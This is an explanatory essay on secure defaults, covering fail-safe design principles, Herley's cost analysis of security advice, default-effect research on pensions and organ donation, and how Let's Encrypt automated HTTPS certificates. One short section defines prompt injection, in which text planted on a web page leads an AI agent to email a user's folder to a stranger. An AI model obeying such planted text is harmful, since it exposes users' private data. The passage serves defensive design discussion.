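# Making the secure path the default: lessons from HTTPS, safe frameworks and passkeys for AI safeguards and agents

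## Why people go around security, and what a secure default changes

A secure default is a setting that protects people who never change it. The idea comes from computer security, where protection long depended on people taking steps such as choosing a strong password, buying a certificate for a website, or reading a warning before clicking past it. Many people did none of this. Several now-common protections spread only after browser makers, software libraries or phones did this work automatically. The best known is HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic and lets the browser check the server's identity. Passkeys, which replace the password at sign-in with a cryptographic key, are a newer example. Makers of AI systems face a similar decision about what an AI model may do on a person's computer when that person hasn't specified.

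In 2023, ten government cyber-security agencies from seven countries, including the US agency CISA, issued *Joint Guidance Security by Design and Default*. It defines secure-by-default products as products that are secure to use "out of the box", with little or no configuration and no extra charge for security features. The agencies wanted to move much of the burden of staying secure from customers to manufacturers.

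Suppose an office laptop arrives set to lock its screen after five idle minutes. That setting is a default, meaning it applies when a person makes no choice. It is a secure default because the laptop still locks if an employee goes to lunch without doing anything. A menu option that switches the lock off is an override, a built-in way to deliberately turn off or bypass a protection. Retyping the password after every lock is friction, meaning the time, effort, money or attention that an option requires from the person who takes it.

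As security becomes more inconvenient, people look for their own workarounds. Sasse and Rashid (2019), in *Human Factors*, describe employees who install mouse-jiggling software so that the screen never locks. The laptop then stays unlocked all afternoon, even though it is still set to lock after five minutes.

### Two principles from 1975

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing protection into computers. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Under this principle, nobody can open a file until a rule grants access. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965.

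Saltzer and Schroeder argued for denying access by default because it makes mistakes easier to notice. Suppose an administrator forgets about a folder of salary records. If access requires permission, a payroll clerk is locked out and soon complains, and the administrator adds the missing rule. If the system lists only the people to keep out, the folder stays open to everyone, and nobody complains because the mistake doesn't interfere with normal work. They expected some objects in any large system to get too little thought, and they wanted those objects closed.

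Under psychological acceptability, another of the eight principles, the interface should be easy enough to use "that users routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly". It should also match the user's idea of what needs protecting. Someone who thinks "only my team should see this" but has to express that in a very different specification language will make errors.

The two principles can conflict. A file server that refuses every request is fail-safe but unusable, so somebody will soon switch it off or put the files elsewhere. Wrongly refusing the payroll clerk is the safer kind of mistake because the clerk will complain, but it also interrupts work that has a deadline. After enough complaints, a tired administrator may give everybody access to everything. Sasse and Rashid report a milder form of this, in which staff fear they will not be able to open documents in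 an access-controlled store when they need them, so they keep private copies that the store's rules do not protect.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their design principles "serve best as warnings" and that a design that violates one needs careful review. In *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, Massacci goes further and argues that denying access may no longer be a sufficient safe default for connected devices, cars and planes. Refusing access in a moving vehicle can cause an accident.

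Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with an alarmed emergency exit, which is a reasonable compromise. The door keeps outsiders out but lets people inside leave immediately in an emergency. The embarrassment of setting off the alarm deters them from using it for routine trips, such as cigarette breaks. Software can work the same way. Sasse and Rashid recommend "break the glass" policies, which let a person without permission through and flag the access.

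### When ignoring advice is reasonable

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people use weak passwords and ignore warnings because much security advice demands effort worth more than the harm it prevents. Organisations often blame laziness or ignorance instead, and prescribe training. Everyone who follows the advice spends effort on it, often daily, but it benefits only those the attack would otherwise have hit. Let H be the harm to each victim, and Δp the amount by which the advice lowers the share of users who fall victim in a year. The advice is worth following, on average, only if each user's yearly effort is valued at less than Δp × H.

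If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up, the average loss is six minutes per user a year, or just under one second a day. Advice that takes each user longer than that to follow uses more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

Herley's main example was phishing, in which a fake site tricks people into typing their passwords. The standard advice was to read web addresses closely. He put direct US losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, 33 cents buys less than three minutes (Herley gives 2.6), so advice that takes each person longer than that a year uses up time worth more than the losses it could prevent.

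Counting time instead of money gives a similar answer. About 0.37% of users fell victim each year, and if each victim lost ten hours, the average user lost 2.22 minutes a year to phishing. Checking addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as much. Valuing people's time at twice the minimum wage, Herley priced the daily checks at $15.9 billion a year nationwide, against $96 million for the victims' clean-up. Users' own losses from stolen money were even smaller, because banks absorbed most of the losses and US rules capped a customer's liability at $50 for a loss reported within two days.

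These are rough estimates from 2009, and the minute a day is an assumption. But even with ten times as many victims, the advice would still cost about sixteen times what it could save. A more serious weakness is that the 0.37% rate comes from a population in which some people were already being careful, and it would presumably rise if they all stopped. The calculation also leaves out losses to third parties, such as an employer whose customer records are stolen because an employee gave away a work password.

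Herley granted that most security advice does some good, and he did not tell anyone to ignore it. Even if following the advice takes more effort than it is worth, that does not prove users rejected it after weighing it up. *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (2018) notes that Herley and the advocates of user education both assume users can interpret risks and decide sensibly once they know of them. The study used a simulation to examine how rational people's security decisions are. The safer, narrower conclusion is that a person who ignores the advice may well be acting reasonably, whether or not they weighed it up.

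A secure default changes this comparison by reducing the effort required of the user. On Herley's figures, a change inside the browser that halved phishing would save the average user about 1.1 minutes a year, or less than a fifth of a second a day. Following any advice would take longer than that, but a setting that requires no action takes none of the user's time, and the maker can spread the cost of building it over every copy.

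Herley estimated the burden of each piece of advice separately, but employees receive them all together. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) reports interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policy. Their decisions depended on the actual and anticipated drawbacks and benefits to themselves, and on those they perceived for the company. The paper proposes that managers treat willingness to comply as a limited budget and manage it like any other. Sasse and Rashid describe how security tasks accumulate through the day, on top of safety rules, diversity training and other demands, and make people more likely to skip the next one. A new password rule can therefore weaken an unrelated protection by using up employees' willingness to comply with it.

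Seventeen interviews cannot show where the limit lies, or whether patience is a fixed amount at all, but later interviews support the general point. *Comply or die is dead* analysed the reasons 126 employees gave for breaking policy and found that the main reason was a perceived conflict with productive work. Researchers at UCL (University College London) interviewed about 100 employees in each of two large organisations and found people making their own security arrangements where the official ones did not work, a practice they named "shadow security". Employees who do this still care about security, and they protect their work as well as they can while getting it done.

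### Four ways to make the secure path easier

A designer can preselect the secure option, automate it, remove the insecure one, or make the insecure one harder to use. These approaches work and fail in different ways, though people tend to call all of them "secure by default".

Preselecting a secure setting means shipping the product with it already on, such as a laptop with its lock enabled. This takes little effort and leaves the owner free to change the setting, so its success depends on how many people leave a preset alone, which researchers have measured for pensions and organ donation. Recital 13 of the EU's Cybersecurity Act asks for the most secure settings possible in the configuration the first user receives. Where a risk and usability analysis shows that this is unworkable, the product should prompt users to choose the secure setting.

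When a laptop locks by default, its user still has to type a password to unlock it. Automation removes that step, because the laptop recognises its owner by face or by a nearby phone and unlocks itself. Sasse and Rashid recommend this kind of implicit authentication over asking for a password many times a day. A machine now does the work, but somebody has to build, maintain and pay for that machine.

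An employer can also delete the menu item that turns off the screen lock, so that nobody has to be persuaded to leave the lock on. But a lecturer who needs the screen on for two hours then has no legitimate way to keep it on, and may turn to mouse-jiggling software, which is easy to find. Removing an insecure option is safest when it had few legitimate uses or when designers can provide another way to meet those needs.

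Finally, the employer can keep the menu item but make it tedious to use, by requiring a form or a phone call to an administrator. *Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) connects this to the compliance budget: people are much more likely to behave securely when security is the default and the insecure act takes more time or effort. It is hard to add this friction only where there is danger, and a warning that also appears when there is none teaches people to dismiss it. Sasse and Rashid expect this alarm fatigue even when only 10% of alarms are false, and they put the false-alarm rate of browsers' certificate warnings at 50% or more. Herley could find no case of a certificate warning saving anyone from harm. People who approve an AI coding agent's actions one by one face the same problem. Warnings work especially badly when users see no secure way to finish the task, so there is little point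 in making the insecure path harder before the secure one is readily available.

### Key pairs, agents and prompt injection

Web certificates and passkeys both rely on key pairs. Software generates two matched numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a message, a device runs the message and the private key through a formula that produces a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can then use a second formula to confirm that the matching private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since. Deriving the private key from the public one would require solving a mathematical problem, such as factoring a very large number, that the designers assume is too hard in practice. People have to send a password at every sign-in and sometimes send it to the wrong site, whereas a private key never has to leave its owner's device.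 A certificate is a signed file in which a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust, ties a web address to a public key. The browser checks the certificate in a fraction of a second, and the person reading the page doesn't need to know about any of this.

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to act on a user's behalf, for example by running commands or browsing the web. In the simplest design, the model only reads and writes text. A conventional program picks out the requests in what the model writes ("run this command", "open this page"), carries them out, and feeds the results back until the task is done. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents as hybrids of language models and ordinary software, with the security problems that ordinary software already has. Agents also have a security problem of their own, prompt injection, in which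 someone plants text to redirect the agent. The user's instructions and the web page the agent is reading both reach the model as text, so the model may obey a sentence on the page that tells it to email the contents of a folder to a stranger.

Digital signatures rest on an explicit assumption that a certain mathematical problem is hard. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) finds it unclear what the corresponding assumption could be for AI agents, which makes provable defences very difficult to build. The harm from an agent that goes wrong then depends heavily on what it can reach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles. Under this principle, an agent should have only the capabilities its current task needs, and anything more should require explicit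 authorisation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that a human administrator may make the policy that sets these limits too permissive, and an administrator worn down by complaints is likely to do so.

### Four questions for comparing cases

A web certificate and a limit on an AI agent have little in common technically, so a comparison needs questions that fit both. The first is who had to act. One browser maker can change a setting for a vast number of people in a single update, while a measure that needs every website owner to do something is held up by the busiest and least interested of them. The second is who spent the money or time, and whether the same people benefited. The third is what override the designers provided, how much effort it took to use, and whether people used it or invented their own. The last is what anyone measured. It is easy to count the laptops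 that have the screen lock switched on, but that count includes laptops kept unlocked by a mouse jiggler.

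## Pensions and organ donation: what research on defaults measured

Most of what researchers know about defaults comes from studies of pensions, organ donation and shopping rather than computers. Researchers treat the default as one part of choice architecture, which is how options are arranged and presented. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that steers people without forbidding anything.

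### Two founding studies

In 2001 Brigitte Madrian, an economist at the University of Chicago, and Dennis Shea, an executive at UnitedHealth Group, published a comparison of two ways of enrolling new employees in a company pension plan. Some employees had to sign up, while the company enrolled others automatically and let them decline. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, reports 86% participation with automatic enrolment and 50% without it. This was a natural experiment, so employees were not randomly assigned to a rule, but a gap of 36 points is hard to explain by differences between the two groups.

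Two years later the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein reported an online experiment in which 161 people said whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined moving to a state where people were donors only if they signed up. Another imagined a state where everybody was a donor unless they declined, and a third group had to choose with no default. White reports that 42% agreed to donate under the first rule, 82% under the second and 79% with no default. Changing the preset answer took one mouse click, so effort can explain little of the gap. Consent was almost as high when people were asked outright as when it was presumed, so it was the default of not donating that lowered it.

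Johnson and Goldstein found a wider gap between European countries in consent to organ donation. Where people had to sign up, consent ran from about 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands. Where the law presumed consent, 86% to nearly 100% of people had not opted out. The Dutch government had tried to persuade people to sign up through an educational campaign and more than 12 million letters, in a country of 15.8 million people, but the consent rate did not change.

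### Why people stay with a preset option

Johnson and Goldstein (2004) argue in *Defaults and Donation Decisions* that people construct an answer to a question such as whether to donate their organs when someone asks it, so the form of the question influences the answer. Researchers usually give three reasons why a preset option then has an advantage.

One reason people stick with defaults is ease. Keeping the default takes no effort, while leaving it may take a form, a phone call or a letter. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement. A second reason is endorsement, which means that people read the default as advice from whoever set it. The third is endowment, which means that people treat the preset option as something they already have, and giving something up feels worse than never having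 had it.

These explanations lead to different predictions when people distrust whoever set the default. If the default works through endorsement, distrust should weaken it and may even turn people against it, since they may do the opposite of what someone they distrust advises. If it works through ease, distrust gives people a reason to opt out but doesn't make opting out any easier, so many should leave when it takes one click but few when it requires a notary. If it works through endowment, trust should matter less, at least once people have lived with a setting for a while, because new customers have little sense of owning a setting they have never used.

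In an experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues, defaults were less effective when people did not trust the person who designed the choice, which supports the first prediction. Customers of a software company with a poor reputation may therefore switch off even a protective setting if doing so is easy.

### How large the effect is

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in with opt-out, covering 73,675 people. The average effect, measured as Cohen's d, was 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no outcome, making an option the default raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points.

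Results varied widely around the average. Forty-six comparisons showed a clear positive effect, ten showed no clear effect, and in two the default backfired. Chance differences between samples accounted for only about 2% of the variation in Jachimowicz and colleagues' data, so the defaults really differed in how well they worked. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a colonoscopy programme that mailed people an appointment with a fixed date and time. Attendance was 22% lower than among people who had to book for themselves.

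To find out why, two trained coders rated how much each study's design probably involved each of the three mechanisms. Defaults had larger effects where the coders saw endorsement (0.32 more for each point on a scale from 0 to 2) or endowment (0.31 more where it was present). Ease made no detectable difference. Effects were also larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental choices.

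The result for ease is only weak evidence that effort does not matter. Few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out, and the coders judged ease from written descriptions rather than from what participants thought. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates the effect of making an option inconvenient at 0.67, but this is based on only five results and the interval runs from 0.14 to 1.19. Even with every factor included, most of the variation in Jachimowicz and colleagues' data was unexplained, so a designer can't use their figures to predict what a particular default will do.

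### The dispute over publication bias

A small study usually reaches statistical significance only if it happens to find a large effect. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will exaggerate the effect and those that found nothing will go unpublished, so an average of the published studies will be too high.

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 440 results on nudges of all kinds and found an average effect size of d = 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. They found signs of publication bias but judged it moderate, and their main result remained the average without an adjustment for that bias.

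Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Their method combines many statistical models, giving the most weight to those that best predict the data. Some models estimate how likely a result was to be published given its direction and significance, and others estimate how the reported effect grows as studies get less precise. Because some publications contributed several related results, the team also ran the analysis with only the most precise result from each study.

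| Type of nudge | Uncorrected d | Corrected d | Corrected, most precise results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, such as labels and social comparisons | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders and pledges | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

When people are evenly split on a yes-or-no choice, a d of 0.1 corresponds to a shift of about five percentage points. The correction therefore reduces the average effect of a nudge from roughly 21 points to 2.

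The letter's title is stronger than its results support. On the full data, Maier and colleagues found the evidence almost evenly balanced between no average effect and some effect. With only the most precise results, the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. The evidence against information nudges was much firmer, with the data 34 times more probable if the average effect was zero than if it was not. In a companion letter, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (2022), Szaszi, Higney and colleagues applied three other corrections and got average effects of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

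Correcting for publication bias requires assumptions about unpublished studies. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published effects are positive, whereas a model centred near zero implies that almost half of all nudges do harm. The model explains the difference by assuming that researchers left the harmful results unpublished. Its near-zero average also depends on the assumption that true effects are spread symmetrically around their mean. Most nudges may instead have a small positive effect and a few a large one, and the published data cannot show which account is right. A method without the symmetry assumption gave an average of 0.37 for the positive results, with an interval of 0.14 to 0.60.

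That criticism of the zero estimate is fair, but 0.37 is not a good replacement, because an average that leaves out the failures is useful only to someone who already knows that a nudge will work.

Counting every trial, published or not, avoids guesswork about unpublished results. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the records of two large US nudge units, teams that test nudges for government agencies, and compared their 126 trials with 26 from academic journals. On average, the targeted behaviour rose by 1.4 percentage points (8% in relative terms) in the nudge units' trials and by 8.7 points (33%) in the journal trials.

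Publication bias probably explains part of this gap, but the two sets of trials also tested different things. Mertens and colleagues, who excluded any trial that combined several techniques, calculated that only 7% of the studies DellaVigna and Linos analysed would have met their criteria. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) object to the 8.7 figure itself in *Meaningless Means #2*, arguing that such averages include invalid tests and combine results that are not comparable. The nudge units' figure is still the better guide to what an organisation's next nudge will achieve, because it includes the trials that failed.

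### Whether defaults hold up better

Defaults seem to survive the correction better than other nudges, though the evidence is fairly indirect. Before any correction, Mertens and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.62 for defaults, the top of their range. Maier and colleagues found evidence against the other two categories of nudge but were undecided about structure, the category that includes defaults. That category also includes changes such as moving dishes to the front of a buffet, and their letter gives no separate corrected figure for defaults.

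In their 2022 letter, Szaszi and colleagues exempt defaults from their pessimism, citing the 2019 analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. That analysis used trim and fill to check for publication bias, a method that adds hypothetical missing studies until small studies scatter evenly around the average. The check raised the estimate from 0.68 to 0.80, which would mean, surprisingly, that large effects were going unreported. Jachimowicz and colleagues advised caution about their bias tests because the studies varied so much. Johnson and Goldstein, who ran the organ-donation experiment, each co-wrote one of these papers, Johnson the 2019 analysis and Goldstein the 2022 letter. Independent tests are therefore worth more here, though the overlap doesn't make either paper wrong.

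Repeated tests of the same default are more convincing because they leave less room for selective publication. One team tested a default on 11 separate groups and found a significant effect in ten of them, which selective publication is very unlikely to explain. Szaszi and colleagues note in their 2025 review that the effect size ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9. A company copying that default could therefore get an effect several times larger or smaller than the previous company did.

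Work from 2025 and 2026 points the same way without settling the size:

- Schäufele-Elbers, Bosnjak and colleagues (2025), in *Nudging meat off the plate in foodservice?*, pooled 33 field experiments in places such as canteens and restaurants, counting what diners actually chose. According to Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge*, making the plant-based dish the default cut meat consumption by 54% on average, and no other kind of nudge had a statistically significant effect. Only 12 of the 78 results involved defaults.
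- A working paper listed by New Economics Papers (2025) pooled existing meta-analyses of nudges and related interventions. Its average effect after correction was 0.063, small but distinguishable from zero.
- Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Beyond Bias*, describe another synthesis, of 14 meta-analyses covering about 30 million people. The average of 0.27 stayed at 0.29 under one correction and fell to 0.004 under another. Structural nudges scored 0.40 and information nudges 0.23, a difference that could be chance.

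Older estimates of the effects of defaults are probably also too high. White notes that recent studies find smaller and less consistent effects than the early ones. It is reasonable to expect that a default will usually move people in the intended direction, by more than a leaflet or reminder would but by less than the 36 or 40 points found in the early studies.

### When the choice changes but the outcome does not

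Enrolling in a pension plan is only a step towards having money in old age. Chicago Booth's *Savings in America* reports that many of the employees in Madrian and Shea's study, once enrolled, never chose a contribution rate or an investment fund and kept the ones their employer had picked. In many cases, this meant missing part of the employer's matching contributions.

The same inertia can reduce saving. Suppose 100 new employees earn the same salary, and 50 of them would sign up unprompted and save 6% of it. The firm instead enrols all 100 automatically at 3%, and 86 stay in without changing the rate. Participation is 36 percentage points higher, but total saving is 14% lower because the people who would have chosen 6% also stay at 3%.

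*For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) found a milder version of this in several years of records from three large firms. Automatic enrolment brought in many more savers, but low default contributions and cautious default funds limited how much they accumulated. On average, the two effects roughly cancelled out. The clearest gains went to people who would otherwise have saved nothing. A default needs a good value as well as high uptake, because a poor value does more harm the more reliably people keep it.

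In Johnson and Goldstein's chart of organ donation by country, the figures for countries with presumed consent count everyone who has not opted out. Austria's 99.98% therefore includes people who would gladly donate, people who never thought about it and people who did not know the rule. Some people have misread the chart as showing the share of people willing to donate. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, quotes the psychologist Dan Ariely describing it that way.

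Johnson and Goldstein also compared actual donations, using data from 1991 to 2001 and adjusting for transplant infrastructure, education and religion. Countries that presumed consent had 16.4 donors per million people, compared with 14.1 elsewhere. That increase of about 16% is worthwhile, but far smaller than the gap of nearly 60 percentage points in recorded consent. An analysis of 1999 data with more Eastern European countries found a larger difference, 16.9 compared with 10.8. Such comparisons cannot rule out that countries with presumed consent differ in some other way that raises donation.

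Presumed consent does not always lead to a transplant. Families may object, doctors may hesitate to treat silence as consent, and an organ may not match anyone waiting. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of presumed-consent policies, concludes that the default is one factor among many and stresses investment in the health services that recover and transplant organs.

An active choice may also provide information that a default removes. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite records from New England in which organ recovery was 32 to 44 percentage points more likely when a medically suitable person had registered as a donor. Some of that gap presumably reflects families who already favoured donation. But relatives can also learn much more about what the person wanted from a registration than from the lack of an objection.

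### Security and privacy settings

Experiments on computer settings have mostly tested nudges other than defaults. *Privacy nudges for disclosure of personal information*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, drew on 54 papers about what makes people reveal more or less about themselves. Of the 84 nudges in those papers, four were defaults. The others included 13 visual or contextual cues, 10 warnings, 10 messages and 8 privacy notices. Most of these give people information and leave the decision to them, the approach that fared worst in Maier and colleagues' correction.

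Johnson and Goldstein report that earlier studies of how people choose internet privacy policies found large default effects. But such experiments measure what people agree to or disclose, not whether anyone later misuses the information. Better evidence on security comes from products in daily use, including browser warnings and automatic enrolment in two-step sign-in.

The general research suggests which security settings suit a default. Conti and colleagues distinguish behaviour that lasts once someone has chosen it from behaviour that a person has to repeat each time. They expect changes to choice architecture to work best for the first kind, though nobody has tested this by sorting the existing trials that way. Disk encryption is the first kind, because a laptop that arrives encrypted stays encrypted. People have to read web addresses closely on every visit, so there is nothing to preset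 unless software does the checking. For comparison, the effect of repeated letters about home energy use fades by 10 to 20% a year once the letters stop.

Conti and colleagues also report that telling people about a nudge does not weaken it, but that its effect depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours. A company can therefore explain its security defaults openly with little loss of effectiveness. It should expect a default to work less well when it interferes with what people are trying to do, as a screen lock does during a long lecture.

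## Let's Encrypt: free certificates issued without human effort

In 2015 a web hosting company could rarely turn on HTTPS for its customers without asking them, because somebody had to buy a certificate for each site, install it and renew it. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that opened to the public that December, issues free certificates entirely by software.

### A certificate in 2015

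*Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, describes the certificate authority they built and the market it entered. In 2015 the five largest authorities charged an average of $178 for a one-year certificate covering a single domain. Prices ran from $69 at GoDaddy to $399 at Symantec, although browsers treated the certificates identically. StartCom had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011 but charged for revoking them. That became a problem in 2014, when the Heartbleed bug exposed servers' private keys and many sites needed to revoke their certificates at once.

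Owners also had to generate a private key, write a certificate signing request (a file asking an authority to certify the matching public key), prove that they controlled the domain, and wait, sometimes for days. Then they had to edit the web server's configuration, which often took over an hour even when the certificate arrived immediately. Many people blindly followed a tutorial. A 2013 study found that owners had configured only 45% of certificates correctly, and had set up about 13% so badly that some visitors could not reach the site.

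They had to repeat all this every year or so, and about 20% of trusted certificates expired before anyone renewed them. An expired certificate triggers a browser warning, so an owner who adopted HTTPS and then forgot to renew could lose more visitors than one who never adopted it. The owner bore these burdens, while much of the benefit went to visitors, whose traffic others on the network could no longer read or alter.

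### How ACME issues a certificate

The builders of Let's Encrypt designed a protocol, ACME (Automated Certificate Management Environment), that lets a program on the web server deal with the authority directly. Suppose a florist's server needs a certificate for the florist's domain:

1. **Account key.** The program, known as an ACME client, creates a key pair and registers the public key with the authority. It signs its later messages with the private key, so it needs no password.
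2. **Order.** The client sends the authority the domain names that the certificate should cover.
3. **Challenge.** The authority replies with a random token and a list of ways to prove control of the domain. Usually the client puts a file containing the token at a set address on the florist's site.
4. **Check.** The client reports that the file is ready, and the authority fetches it. Someone who doesn't control the site should not be able to put it there.
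5. **Signing request.** The client sends a certificate signing request containing the public key that the website will use, which is separate from the account key.
6. **Issuance.** The authority signs the certificate and returns it, and the client installs it.

ACME has no separate procedure for renewal. The client requests a new certificate before the old one expires, and the florist doesn't need to know about either certificate.

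Clients completed 266 million challenges in the 90 days before 22 September 2019. Of these, 86% used a file on the site and 13% used a record in DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses.

An attacker who can divert the authority's request to another machine can pass the challenge and get a certificate for someone else's site. Let's Encrypt therefore sends its request from several places on the internet at once. Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 64 Days From February 2027* (2026) reports a plan to increase the number of requests from five to seven in November 2026.

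The designers also made a mistake in one of the early challenges, which relied on hosting companies to stop customers from uploading certificates for domains they did not own. In 2018 the researcher Franz Rosén showed that hosting companies often failed to do this, so one customer could obtain a certificate for another's site. Let's Encrypt immediately disabled the challenge, then allowed it only for a few hosts without the flaw, and later replaced it.

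Let's Encrypt's software has no way for staff to create a certificate by hand or make an exception, because human errors had led other authorities to issue certificates to the wrong people.

### Why free and automated go together

Some earlier certificate authorities had offered free certificates and others had offered some automation, but Aas and colleagues write that none had combined the two. They argue that free certificates and automation depend on each other.

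Free certificates depend on automation because paying people to check each request would cost too much. Let's Encrypt had 13 full-time staff in 2019 and expected to spend about $3.3 million that year, not counting donated services. It was issuing a million certificates a day by September 2018, according to the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG, 2025), the non-profit that runs it. At that rate, the 2019 budget comes to less than one cent per certificate.

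Automation is also much less useful if certificates cost money. A hosting company with a million customers can request a million certificates with a script, but at $69 each it would have to pay $69 million or ask every customer to pay. Even for a single site, an expired credit card could stop a renewal.

Donors pay for Let's Encrypt instead, and corporate sponsors provided 83% of its funding in 2018. But ISRG worries that people will take a service they never think about for granted and stop supporting it.

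Let's Encrypt also spread quickly because browsers didn't have to change. DANE, another way of checking a server's identity without paying an authority, appeared in 2012, but hardly anyone adopted it. Server operators and browser makers each had no reason to support it until the other did. Let's Encrypt issued ordinary certificates, and IdenTrust, an authority that browsers already trusted, vouched for them.

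The builders made these certificates valid for 90 days when three-year certificates were the norm (Helme 2026, *The First Reduction in Their History*). They wanted a period short enough that few people would put up with renewing by hand, but long enough that someone who had to could manage it. This made renewing by hand more work, but only once there was an easier way to do it. A short lifetime also limits the harm from a stolen key, because some browsers never check whether an authority has revoked a certificate.

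More frequent renewal did not lead to more expired certificates. In 2019, 2.2% of the top million sites with Let's Encrypt certificates were serving an expired one, compared with 3.9% of HTTPS sites overall. Popular sites may be better run, so automation may not explain the whole difference.

### Who switched HTTPS on

A florist who uses a drag-and-drop website builder can't install an ACME client, because the hosting company runs the server. The hosting company therefore decided whether the site used HTTPS. By 2019, around 200 hosting providers had built Let's Encrypt into their services, and some turned on HTTPS for every customer.

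Aas and colleagues traced where certificate requests came from. A plugin for cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies often use, accounted for about half of all domains with a Let's Encrypt certificate. Certbot, a client for people who run their own servers, accounted for half of all client machines, counted by network address, but only 11% of domains. Squarespace, a website builder, hosted 4.9 million site names with Let's Encrypt certificates and requested the certificates from fewer than 50 network addresses. The largest network was Unified Layer, which hosts sites for Bluehost, HostGator and other brands. It had nearly 34 million names, or 27% of all Let's Encrypt names the researchers could reach.

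On some of these networks, such as Amazon's and Hetzner's, customers choose their own certificates. The largest providers that gave certificates to all their customers automatically accounted for 34% of Let's Encrypt names, or tens of millions of names whose owners did not have to do anything.

Automatic HTTPS resembles automatic enrolment in a pension, but without a contribution rate that the employer might set too low. The site gets the same encryption as one whose owner set it up manually, and it is free, so owners have little reason to opt out.

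### How much of the rise was due to Let's Encrypt

HTTPS use was already rising before Let's Encrypt issued its first certificate. According to *Celebrating Ten Years of Encrypting the Web with Let’s Encrypt* (Hoffman-Andrews, 2023), Firefox loaded 27% of pages over HTTPS in 2013. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) puts the share of page loads at 39% by the time Let's Encrypt started work. The share later levelled off at around 80% worldwide and close to 95% in the United States.

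Let's Encrypt directly protected only a small part of that traffic. In early 2019 it had issued more valid certificates than all other authorities combined, but its certificates secured 3.6% of the full handshakes (connection set-ups) made by users of Firefox's test version. If handshakes are a fair guide to page loads, and 80% of page loads used HTTPS, Let's Encrypt directly secured about 3 percentage points of the roughly 40-point rise in HTTPS's share of page loads since its launch.

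The share is small because people spend most of their time on popular sites, and most of those sites used other certificate authorities. Among sites with HTTPS, 35% of the top million used Let's Encrypt, but only 20% of the top 100,000 and 5% of the top thousand. None of the top hundred did until Stack Overflow switched in July 2019.

Let's Encrypt accounts for more of the growth in HTTPS when we count sites instead of visits, but still not all of it. Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 sites that stayed in the top million from 2015 to 2019. The number without HTTPS fell by 41,780, from 62,142 to 20,362, and by the end 30,229 of the sites used Let's Encrypt. Even if all of those had been new to HTTPS, other authorities would account for more than a quarter of the increase, and many had switched from another authority. Comodo, a commercial competitor, also grew, from 17,624 of these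 sites to 32,059. Among less popular sites, most of those that adopted Let's Encrypt had never had HTTPS before.

Browser makers were also pressing sites to change during these years, by marking plain HTTP pages as not secure. Nobody tested the warnings and the free certificates separately, but each probably helped, and Aas himself writes that "we can't claim all the credit". The warnings would have been much harder to justify if a site owner's only remedy had required $178 and an hour's work. The safest reading is that Let's Encrypt brought HTTPS to millions of small sites that would otherwise have gone without it, and that most of the rise in encrypted page loads happened on large sites that could always have afforded it.

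Let's Encrypt's recent growth is weaker evidence of improved security than its earlier growth. The number of websites it serves grew 55% during 2025, from 492 million to 762 million, while the worldwide share of encrypted page loads barely changed. ISRG attributes the growth to the web getting bigger, though it is hard to believe that the web grew by half in a year.

In November 2026, Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt Wins €1M for Post-Quantum Certificates as It Marks 12 Years* (2026) put the total at over 750 million, short of the billion ISRG had expected at about that time. Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt Builds ClickHouse Data Warehouse as Hickory DNS Ships Security Release* (2026) reports that ISRG had meanwhile retired the scripts behind its public statistics because they kept breaking. The two totals may therefore not be exactly comparable.

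### From 90 days to 45

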